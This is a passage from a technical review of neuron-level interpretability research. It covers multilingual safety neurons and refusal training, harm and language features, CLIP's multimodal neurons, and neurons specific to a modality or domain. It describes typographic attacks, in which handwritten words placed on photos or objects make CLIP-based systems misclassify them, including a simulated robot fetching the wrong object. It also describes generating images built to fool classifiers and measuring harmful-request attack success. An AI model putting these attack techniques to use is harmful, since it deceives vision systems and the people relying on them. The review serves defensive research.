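For each language, they list the 3% of these neurons in each layer that most affect the model's output on harmful requests. They then remove those that are also on the list for ordinary requests. This leaves a set of safety neurons M_ℓ for language ℓ. The shared safety neurons of a less-resourced language are the ones it has in common with English:

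S_ℓ = M_ℓ ∩ M_English

If the safety neurons are 1 to 4 for Korean and 3 to 6 for English, the shared set is {3, 4}. A neuron that Korean shares with Thai but not with English is excluded. The definition therefore presupposes that English is the center of the network of shared neurons, so it can't be used to test whether this is true.

Zhang and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that less-resourced languages have no defenses of their own and rely "strictly" on the neurons they share with English. The shared neurons' effect on refusal is a little over a third as large as that of the full sets in Qwen3-8B, and about a sixth as large in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison isn't exact, because the averages for the full sets include English, and a smaller set would naturally have a smaller effect. But if refusal relied strictly on the shared neurons, the two effects should be about equal.

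They also report that models refuse more reliably in languages with more safety neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap figures in their appendix. In Llama, the neuron lists for harmful and ordinary requests overlap by 94.8% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. If both lists contain 3% of the neurons, Bengali has about 70% more safety neurons than English, yet the model is far less safe in Bengali.

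### Training the English safety neurons

These neurons are good targets for training, whatever they do in the original model. Zhang and colleagues translated 802 harmful English requests with safe refusals into less-resourced languages, then trained only the parameters of the English safety neurons. They trained all of these neurons, including those not shared with other languages, hoping that more of them would become active in the less-resourced languages.

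The table shows the share of harmful requests in the MultiJail benchmark that the model fulfills (the attack success rate), averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English data only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| All languages, random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
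| All languages, English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

The improvement was largest in the less-resourced languages. In Llama, the rate fell from 66% to 6% for Bengali and from 30% to 4% for Korean. Accuracy on school maths problems and a general knowledge test hardly changed in Gemma and Qwen, so the models probably had not begun to refuse everything. Zhang and colleagues give examples of harmless requests that the trained model answers, but do not report how often it refuses such requests.

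The training data included Bengali refusals, so the gain in Bengali does not by itself show that safety transfers from English. A better test left one language out of the training data at a time. When Bengali was left out, attacks on Llama in Bengali succeeded 13% of the time on one benchmark and 15% on another, compared with 66% to 73% before training. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which starting rate belongs to which benchmark.) Most of the improvement therefore carries over to a language that the safety training didn't include.

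It is less clear how much the choice of neurons matters. On MultiJail, training random neurons achieved about 60% of the improvement in Gemma and Llama, but almost none in Qwen. The trained set also seems larger than it should be. Its reported size, 0.51% of Llama's parameters or about 3% of its attention weights, matches the full list of neurons important for harmful requests, whereas the safety neurons left after the subtraction should make up less than 0.3%. The training may therefore have included many neurons that also matter for ordinary requests.

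### Feed-forward neurons in vision-language assistants

Two further studies looked for safety neurons in the feed-forward blocks of vision-language assistants, which answer questions about images. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by multiplying its average activation by the length of its output weights. They kept the neurons that scored high on harmful requests but not on harmless ones.

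In Qwen3-VL-8B, French, Spanish and German share about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese shares about 30% to 40% with the Indo-European languages. Within a single language, requests whose harm is mainly in the image share 70% to 80% of their safety neurons with requests whose harm is mainly in the text. Language-selective neurons show a similar pattern across languages, with more overlap between related ones.

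Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, then kept only the neurons that respond to both kinds of harm and that English shares with at least one other language. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these shared neurons affected refusal nearly five times as much as each language's remaining safety neurons. This suggests a larger role for shared neurons than Zhang and colleagues' attention results do. But without the sizes of the two sets, we can't tell whether each shared neuron matters more or whether there are more of them.

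They trained the shared neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, on English refusals alone. The table gives attack success rates averaged over ten languages. The number before the slash is for harm mainly in the image, and the number after it is for harm mainly in the text.

| Model | Untrained | Random neurons | Shared safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.1% / 29.3% | 17.7% / 14.5% | 4.9% / 5.6% |
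| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 23.6% / 16.2% | 12.4% / 9.0% | 5.7% / 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7% / 19.6% | 19.3% / 12.4% | 10.0% / 6.9% |

The improvement extended to Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian, which were not used to select the neurons. In Qwen, the average rates for these four languages fell from 35.2% to 13.0% and from 21.3% to 8.5%. English-only training was much less reliable in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where it made Gemma less safe. The two studies used different models, neurons and data, so the cause of the discrepancy is unknown.

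Training random neurons achieved half to two thirds of the improvement in this experiment. In Shi and colleagues' earlier study, which used the same Qwen model and benchmark but training data in ten languages, it achieved about 90%. This may be because the choice of neurons matters most when a model has to transfer what it learns from English to other languages. But the training settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

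Some of the added safety may come from more refusals in general. After training, Gemma refused 20 of 218 harmless requests, up from 4. Qwen refused 14 of the same requests, down from 15, so the training does not always have this side effect.

### Safety features and language features

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) asked whether the parts of a model that handle safety can be separated from those that identify the language. They studied sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in eight languages.

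They gave each model potentially harmful questions and had three other language models judge whether its answers were harmful. For a feature with activation s, the safety score is

score = I(s; y) · sign(Δ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and Δ is the feature's average activation before harmful answers minus its average before harmless ones. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about y. If half the answers are harmful, a feature that perfectly separates harmful from harmless answers scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and an unrelated feature scores zero. The five features with the highest scores are the harm features, and the five with the most negative scores are the harmless features. The same formula identifies language features, with y equal to 1 if the prompt is in a given language.

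A harm feature in this sense predicts that the model is about to give a harmful answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

Two features can be different and still push the residual stream in nearly the same direction. To detect this, Upadhyaya and Sikdar compare the features' decoder vectors, the directions that they add to the residual stream. For two sets of features A and B,

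DecCos(A, B) = average over i in A of [ max over j in B of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

where wᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. Each harm feature is matched with the most similar language feature, and the similarities are averaged. If the best matches for five harm features have cosines of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, DecCos is 0.5.

In the last third of the layers, the average DecCos between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, where it reached 0.57 for Hindi. In Gemma it was only about 0.08 to 0.13 in most languages. Even Gemma's values are above the roughly 0.02 expected from random directions in a space of this size. But decoder vectors aren't random, and the paper doesn't compare these values with those for arbitrarily chosen features from the same layer.

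Safety features predict the model's answers best in late layers. The peaks for both harm and harmless features fall in the last third of the network for all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma, and for five of the eight in Llama. In Llama and Gemma, the features of different languages are most similar in the middle third. But in Qwen, the features of Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese are most similar in late layers, where the DecCos between Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless features reaches 0.75.

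English is the most isolated language in the late layers of all three models. Its safety features have a DecCos of at most about 0.10 with those of any other language in Llama and Gemma, and at most 0.25 in Qwen. This counts against the idea that English anchors safety in other languages, at least near the output. English could still be an anchor in the middle layers, where Wang and colleagues found their refusal directions.

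### The language cost of safety edits

If safety and language features point in similar directions, changing one should disturb the other. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested this by suppressing the five harm features for Hindi at one late layer during the first 100 tokens of each answer.

| Model | DecCos of harm and language features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
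|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76% |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79% |
| Gemma | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95% |

Harmful answers became rarer in all three models, but a substantial part of the output from Llama and Qwen was no longer in Hindi. Gemma's output stayed in Hindi.

The reduction in harm may be smaller than it looks, because the judges were instructed to count incoherent, repetitive and nonsensical answers as safe. In Qwen, harmful answers fell by 31 percentage points, but only 21% of all answers were less than fully fluent, so at least 10 points of the reduction must come from fluent answers. In Llama, harmful answers fell by 19 points and 24% of all answers were less than fully fluent, so damaged text could in principle account for the whole reduction. That is unlikely, since many of those answers were probably still understandable, but the paper doesn't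 separate the effect of damaged text from a real reduction in harm.

The language cost also varies within one model. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar applied the harm features they had found in Llama to a second benchmark, harmful answers fell by about 7 points in each of four languages. The share of output in the intended language changed by very different amounts:

| Language | DecCos | Fall in harmful answers | Loss of the intended language |
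|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.18 | 7.1 points | 4 points |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 7.2 points | 11 points |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 6.9 points | 20 points |

The adverse effect increases with DecCos, except that Chinese and Vietnamese are in the reverse order. Four languages are too few to establish a general rule, and English could also be more robust simply because it dominates the training data.

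A stronger test compared two sets of features in the same model, layer and languages. In Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed Vietnamese harmless features and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. When the features were closely aligned with the language features, the share of output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, and only 64% of answers remained fully fluent. When the features were nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share changed by about one point. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6% with the aligned set and to 17.2% with the nearly perpendicular set.

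This supports using DecCos as a warning sign, although the second set of features may have preserved the language partly because it changed the model less overall. Oddly, inserting harm features reduced harmful answers. The judges counted incoherent text as safe, so damage to the output may explain some of the reduction in the first case.

Editing a layer where harmless features and language features are less similar may avoid many of the side effects. At layer 18 of Llama, the DecCos between German harmless features and German language features is only 0.09. Strengthening the harmless features there cut harmful answers from 28.3% to 16.2%, while the share of output in German fell by about 6 points and 92% of answers were fully fluent.

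That layer is in the middle third of the network, as is the part of Llama where Wang and colleagues found their parallel refusal directions. Models may therefore compute whether to refuse in a form that languages largely share, and only later combine the result with the signals for writing in a particular language. Measuring the similarity between the refusal direction and the language features at every layer of the same model would test this.

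## Neurons that respond to words and pictures in CLIP

Some neurons respond both to a picture of a thing and to its written name. Researchers first described such neurons in CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in one shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

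sim(I, t) = ⟨v_I, v_t⟩ / (‖v_I‖ · ‖v_t‖)

CLIP classifies a photo by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the most similar text. A caption about Spider-Man can accompany a photograph, a comic panel or a poster that shows little more than his name, so training pushes all three images towards similar vectors. Neurons that respond to all three would be one way to produce that similarity.

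### Photographs, drawings and written names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that respond to both words and pictures in the image encoders of four CLIP models. These encoders are ResNets, a type of convolutional network, so a "neuron" here is a channel of the last convolutional layer rather than an element of a feed-forward block. The model they studied most has about 2,560 such neurons.

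To study each neuron, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" collects the dataset images that activate it most. The paper also uses feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the neuron's activation until the image shows what the neuron responds to. Because a neuron may respond to several kinds of image, the paper introduces a version that steers the result towards a theme, such as faces or text. It also records which English words, rendered as images, activate the neuron most.

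| Neuron | Photographs | Drawings and symbols | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | Comics, spider icons | "spider" |
| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language | Drawn expressions | "joy" (happiness), "OMG!" (surprise) |
| Regions | Buildings, clothing, wildlife, faces | World maps, even without labels | Names of countries and cities |

By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

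Goh and colleagues studied only neurons in CLIP's image encoder, which receives written words as pixels. The text encoder, which receives tokens, is a separate network. Tokenization therefore can't explain these neurons' responses, though it can explain those of some language-selective neurons.

A word's script still affects which neurons it activates. One "positivity" neuron responds to images of "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to the Indonesian "Selamat", although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be English. But Goh and colleagues found no example of a word in a non-Latin script that activated neurons for its meaning. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing instead activates the neuron for the corresponding region, so the encoder seems to treat it as a sign of place. Goh and colleagues suggest that more text in Latin-script languages may have passed the filter,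 or that a new language may be easier to learn from little data when its alphabet is already familiar.

Most concepts have no neuron of their own in CLIP. The model can often recognize a photo of San Francisco, but *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that a search for a San Francisco neuron failed. CLIP represents most people, and many emotions, with combinations of neurons. For example, "bored" is roughly the sum of a "relaxed" neuron and a "grumpy" one.

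### One concept or several

A neuron can respond to many kinds of image without being polysemantic if the images are related, as they are for the Spider-Man neuron. Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%.

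One polysemantic neuron in CLIP responds to actors and velociraptors. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially in one respect, here spelling, and then extend in different directions. They suggest that the overlap may be left over from early training, when the model couldn't yet tell the concepts apart, but they don't rule out coincidence.

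Some neurons are harder to classify. A neuron for immigration responds to Latin America, and one for terrorism responds to images of the word "Muslim". The concepts in each pair are distinct, but prejudiced associations in the training data could link them. Whether such a neuron encodes one concept or two depends on whether concepts are separated by how they differ in the world or by how the training data associates them.

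The images that activate a neuron most strongly can misrepresent what it usually responds to. Goh and colleagues labeled more than 400 images that activated an East Africa neuron to different degrees, without seeing the activations. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium responses, which were much more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. A neuron for Donald Trump was more consistent. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while photos of associates such as Mike Pence activated it less.

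### Typographic attacks

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else should make the model misclassify that other thing. This is called a typographic attack, and it needs only pen and paper. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a photo of a dog activates this neuron, and CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

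To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text eight times over each of 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. An attack succeeded if the intended class became the most likely one.

| Intended class | Text written on the photo | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 46.5% |
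| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The attacks' success rates don't describe an average word, because Goh and colleagues picked the texts for "waste container", "Siamese cat" and "piggy bank" by looking for neurons sensitive to writing, and found "shark" by testing short class names for effective attacks.

Shared neurons would explain the attacks, but the attacks could also work without them. If one neuron responded only to real piggy banks and another only to the words "piggy bank", the attack would work just as well as long as both moved the image's vector towards the text "a photo of a piggy bank". Training also encourages this arrangement, because captions often repeat the words in an image, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) describes.

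In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) used CLIP's image encoder alone to match photographs to images of written class names. It chose the right name for 15.6% of photos among 365 types of scene and for 10.6% among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 0.3% and 0.1% by chance, so a written word and the thing it names get somewhat similar vectors. But the encoder must also represent spelling separately from meaning, because CLIP matched images of nonsense strings to the right string among 20,000 in 62% of cases, compared with 76% for real words.

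They then trained two linear projections, one to keep the information about spelling and the other to remove it:

| Test | Original CLIP | Spelling kept | Spelling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images of real words to the words | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Classifying ordinary photos | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Classifying photos with text written on them | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |

The projection that keeps spelling uses only 64 of the output's 512 dimensions. Removing spelling lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by six points and recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to written text, although Materzyńska and colleagues call the separation clean. The output can be partly separable even if many neurons respond to both words and pictures, because other neurons carry information about spelling alone. Goh and colleagues had found some of these, including one that detects the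 ending "-ing".

### From one neuron to the output

Later CLIP models mostly use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches and becomes the image's vector. Neurons in these models are units in the feed-forward hidden layers, as in language models.

Ablation is a poor way to find out what one such neuron does, since other neurons can compensate. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is also negligible. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured what the neuron contributes through later attention heads, which copy information from the patches to the class token. For image I, this second-order effect is

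φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I, h) · P W_h w

summed over all tokens i and all heads h in later layers. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and aᵢ is the share of attention that head h gives to that token when it updates the class token. The vector w holds the neuron's output weights, W_h is the head's transformation of what it copies, and P maps the result into the space that images share with texts. If the neuron has an activation of 2 at a patch and a head gives that patch 0.3 of its attention, the contribution is 0.6 times the fixed vector P W_h w.

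Different heads can move the output in different directions, but replacing each neuron's effect with a multiple of its main direction, plus a constant, hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. In layer 9 of a 12-layer model, though, that direction explained only 48% of the variance in the effect, so classification accuracy is not a sensitive test of the approximation. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

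Because the direction r lies in the same space as text, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it by a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ Σⱼ γⱼ tⱼ

An algorithm selects the texts from a pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words, and gives each a weight γⱼ. For one neuron, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images showed both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues treat cars and boats as separate concepts, although a neuron for expensive vehicles would produce much the same list. A second list for this neuron, drawn from a pool of image descriptions, is harder to explain. It includes a limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds.

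Approaching the model's original accuracy took up to 128 texts per neuron, a large number for a space with 512 dimensions. Some of those texts may be included only because they improve the fit. The formula also omits a neuron's effects on other neurons and on the attention patterns of later heads.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied the same kind of encoder as Goh and colleagues. Representing each neuron with one direction reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions reduced it to 70.0%. Using one direction for each pair of a neuron and an attention head preserved the full 70.7%. A neuron's meaning depends partly on which head passes on its activation. For instance, a butterfly neuron contributes through one of the heads mainly when the image shows clothing with butterflies on it. Pairs were more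 specific than whole neurons, but many still responded to unrelated things.

### Predicting mistakes from mixed neurons

If one neuron responds to elephants and also pushes the output towards "dog", adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP classify the cat as a dog. Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to produce misleading images automatically. To make pictures of dogs look like deer, for example, they first computed the direction that separates the two classes:

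v = (text vector for "deer") − (text vector for "dog")

They selected the 100 neurons whose directions were most closely aligned with v, then scored each word j by its weight in those neurons:

score(j) = Σₙ γⱼₙ ⟨v, rₙ⟩

where n runs over the selected neurons. A language model wrote image descriptions that combined high-scoring words with a dog and left out deer, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The researchers removed any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog. The table gives the number of misclassified pictures per 100, averaged over three runs. For the "similar words" column, they chose words by their similarity to v, without using neurons.

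| Object and intended mistake | Random neurons | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

The neurons predicted mistakes that word similarity alone did not, most clearly for dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the images did not fool the model, possibly because other neurons still detected the real object. Disabling the selected neurons and reclassifying the images that did fool it would show whether those neurons caused the mistakes.

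### Typographic attacks on newer encoders

Later encoders are still vulnerable, though some much less than others. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They had 99 image-text models choose between the object's name and the written word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photos with the words covered up.

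| Image encoder | Training data | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

With only two options, an accuracy below 50% means that the model labeled the image by the word more often than by the object. In the table, only OpenAI's original models scored this low. SigLIP, which uses a different training loss, did best of these five, but it was also trained on different data, so the loss may not be the reason.

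Training data alone can make a large difference. In ten versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different data sets, accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68% to 92%. Vulnerability may also pass from one model to another through data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* points out that the creators of LAION-2B filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, which could have favored images containing the words of their captions.

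The weakness can carry over into systems built on these encoders. Westerhoff and colleagues found that it also affects vision-language assistants, though less when the language model is larger. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers naming the object a simulated household robot was looking for. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot's standard detector is not susceptible, so they had added CLIP to its perception. The success rate therefore doesn't apply to household robots in general.

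### Separate attention heads for written words

Work on vision transformers has shifted the explanation of typographic attacks from shared neurons towards attention. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the class token at each layer to predict either the object in an image or a word written over it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added both kinds of information, and feed-forward layers tended to reduce how much a classifier could recover. On one benchmark, silencing at most 10% of the attention heads raised accuracy on attacked photos by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by less than one point.

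Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, separated the heads more precisely. They learned a set of features for each head and measured how similar the images that activate each feature are. Images that activate an object feature look alike, whereas those that activate a text feature may have only writing in common. The researchers also measured how much each feature depends on the image patches that contain text. In late layers, heads with low image similarity also tended to depend on text, so low similarity is not simply a sign of polysemantic features.

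Liu and colleagues stopped the text heads from passing information from the patches to the class token. Averaged over five encoders, accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' attack photos rose from 45.6% to 75.8% or 82.4%, depending on which score they used to select the heads. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 81.5% to 81.1% or 80.5%. Liu and colleagues describe this drop as below 1%, but their largest model lost 2.9 points. Silencing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

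Written words and objects reach the class token through partly different heads, because silencing shared heads would have damaged recognition of both. This doesn't rule out shared neurons. Hufe and colleagues tested only the class token, and a neuron active at the image patches could respond to both a spider and the word "spider" before different heads pass the information to the class token.

Neither study repeated Goh and colleagues' comparison of how single neurons respond to photographs, drawings and written names, so it remains unclear how common Spider-Man-like neurons are in newer encoders. To find out, researchers could measure neurons' second-order effects for photographs and for written names, separating the part that passes through the text heads from the part that passes through the other heads. This would show whether the same neurons contribute to both routes.

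## Silencing and editing modality-specific and domain-specific neurons

A neuron can be active mostly on images, or mostly on medical images, even if the model can process those images without it. Researchers have tested what such neurons do in vision-language assistants, which join an image encoder to a language model. They have silenced the neurons, edited them to change single facts, and frozen them during training. Silencing neurons chosen only for their activity has usually changed little. Silencing neurons chosen in some other ways does serious damage, but the experiments rarely show that the damage is limited to one modality.

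### Neurons for kinds of image

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy score LAPE to five image domains instead of languages: everyday scenes, medical scans, documents, driving and satellite images. They studied LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, two assistants built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. They calculated the score separately for neurons in the image encoder, the connector that turns its output into inputs for the language model, and the language model, then selected the lowest-scoring 1% in each.

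Everyday scenes had the fewest domain-specific neurons in both image encoders, with 65 in LLaVA-NeXT compared with 465 for satellite images. Huo and colleagues suggest that a domain needs fewer dedicated neurons if the model saw more of it in training. Tang and colleagues make the same guess about English. As with English, the score may have missed neurons that are inactive only for everyday scenes.

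The table shows scores on each domain's questions before and after silencing that domain's neurons in all parts of the model.

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT, before | LLaVA-NeXT, after | InstructBLIP, before | InstructBLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| Medical scans | 34.4 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 18.0 |
| Satellite images | 42.5 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
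| Documents | 59.2 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

Six scores fell, by at most 4 points, and four rose. The largest rise, for driving in LLaVA-NeXT, is probably an error. Silencing only the connector's neurons left the other four scores unchanged and did not measurably change the model's final internal state, yet the driving score rose to 24.2. Both models also have the same driving score before silencing, 20.6, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

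Silencing domain-specific neurons changed LLaVA-NeXT's internal state at the last layer by 17% to 50%, depending on the domain, compared with 8% to 33% for random neurons. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models carry domain-specific information that they fail to use, but the models may not need these neurons. Huo and colleagues give no accuracy figure for silencing random neurons, so it isn't clear whether the 4-point loss on satellite images is unusual. In a larger LLaVA-NeXT, silencing the satellite neurons in the language model alone lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, while silencing those in the encoder and connector as well lowered it by only 4.0.

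Each domain also consists of a single data set with its own style of question. A "satellite neuron" in the language model could therefore respond to the way people ask about satellite images.

### Silencing 2% of a model

Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, found much larger losses when they silenced neurons they had identified as important for text, images, video or sound. They grouped the tokens of each prompt by modality, with a separate group for the model's formatting markers. They then scored each neuron for each group by combining five measures: how often the neuron is active, its average activation, its maximum activation, and two attention-weighted averages. Finally, they set the highest-scoring neurons, about 2% of the total, to zero.

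Silencing the selected neurons lowered the average score of Qwen2-VL, which takes images and video, from 0.56 to 0.24 on four tests. It lowered that of Qwen2-Audio, which takes sound, from 0.69 to 0.31 on three tests. Silencing a random 2% had no effect. These are the largest losses among all the combinations of data sets that Huang and colleagues used to select neurons. For Qwen2-VL, the average score after silencing was 0.40 across the 15 combinations and 0.46 when neurons were selected with all four data sets. Selecting with all four therefore did less damage than selecting with only the text and video questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that the captioning data, which repeats the same prompt for every image, makes the selection worse.

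The performance losses in the main experiments show that the models need these neurons, but not that any neuron is specific to one modality. The score ranks neurons within each modality without comparing modalities, so the same neuron can be near the top of every list. Those experiments also silenced every modality's neurons at once. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy on MMLU, a text-only knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers.

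Much of the damage may come from silencing neurons with extreme activations, which a model could need for any kind of input. Silencing neurons chosen only for how often they are active lowered one score from 0.90 to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on how the selection was spread over layers and modalities. Silencing those chosen by maximum activation lowered it to between 0.66 and 0.85.

Huang and colleagues silenced the neurons for each modality separately on image captioning and found that the damage grew with the number of modalities silenced. But because captioning requires both processing an image and producing text, a damage matrix like the ones for languages would be more informative. It would test the effect of silencing image neurons on text-only questions and text neurons on image tasks.

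### The same fact in words and in pictures

A question about the singer Cher's birth name can include her name or show her photo and ask about the person in it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, compared the neurons that contribute to the answers in such pairs of questions. They ranked neurons by contribution score, which multiplies a neuron's activation at the end of the prompt by how strongly its output weights favor the answer. They used three prompts for each fact: a text-only question with the name, a photo with a question that omits the name, and a photo with a question that includes it.

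In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the top neurons for the text-only and photo prompts was 0.022 for the top 1,000 and 0.018 for the top 50. In Qwen-VL, another vision-language assistant, the overlap was about 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store knowledge in separate pathways for each modality, but that conclusion is too strong for Qwen-VL at least.

The prompts also differ in wording, but this probably isn't the main reason for the low overlap in InstructBLIP. The two prompts with a photo differ in wording too, since only one names the person, yet their top neurons had an overlap of about 0.93.

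The photo itself is harder to rule out as a cause of the low overlap. Any picture adds a block of image tokens to the prompt, which could change the top neurons regardless of what the picture shows. Asking the text question with an unrelated picture would test this. If the overlap with the text-only prompt is again about 0.02, the neurons are responding to the presence of a picture, and the low overlap doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Comparing two paraphrases of the text-only question would show how much overlap to expect when the modality stays the same. Fu and colleagues report neither comparison.

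One of their own examples also casts doubt on the storage explanation. For a question about which country Angora rabbits come from, the text neuron they highlight in InstructBLIP favors country names. The one they highlight for both photo prompts favors "golf" and "hole", which have no obvious connection to rabbits or countries. In LLaVA-1.5, a third assistant, the text-only prompt and the prompt with photo and name share a neuron that favors "country".

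### Editing both sets of neurons

If a model stores a fact twice, correcting one copy should leave the other out of date. Fu and colleagues report this problem in existing methods for editing facts: a model gives the new answer when it sees the photo, but often returns to the old one when the question is text-only. Their own method, DECODE, edits the two sets of neurons in turn. For each fact, it selects the top 20 or 40 neurons for the text-only prompt and the same number for the photo prompt. It then learns an offset z for the output weights of each selected neuron u:

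new weights of u = old weights of u + zᵤ

The offsets for the photo neurons are trained on the photo question and those for the text neurons on the text question, with the loss

loss = −log p(new answer | prompt) + λ · KL(edited model, original model)

The first term rewards the new answer. The second penalizes changes to the model's other predictions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

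The table shows how often, in percent, the edited models gave the new answer to text-only questions (before the slash) and questions with a photo (after it). SERAC keeps its edits in an external memory, and FiNE edits selected neurons.

| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 |
| SERAC | 28 / 100 | 27 / 100 | 28 / 100 |
| FiNE | 68 / 86 | 93 / 97 | 80 / 92 |
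| DECODE | 96 / 92 | 94 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

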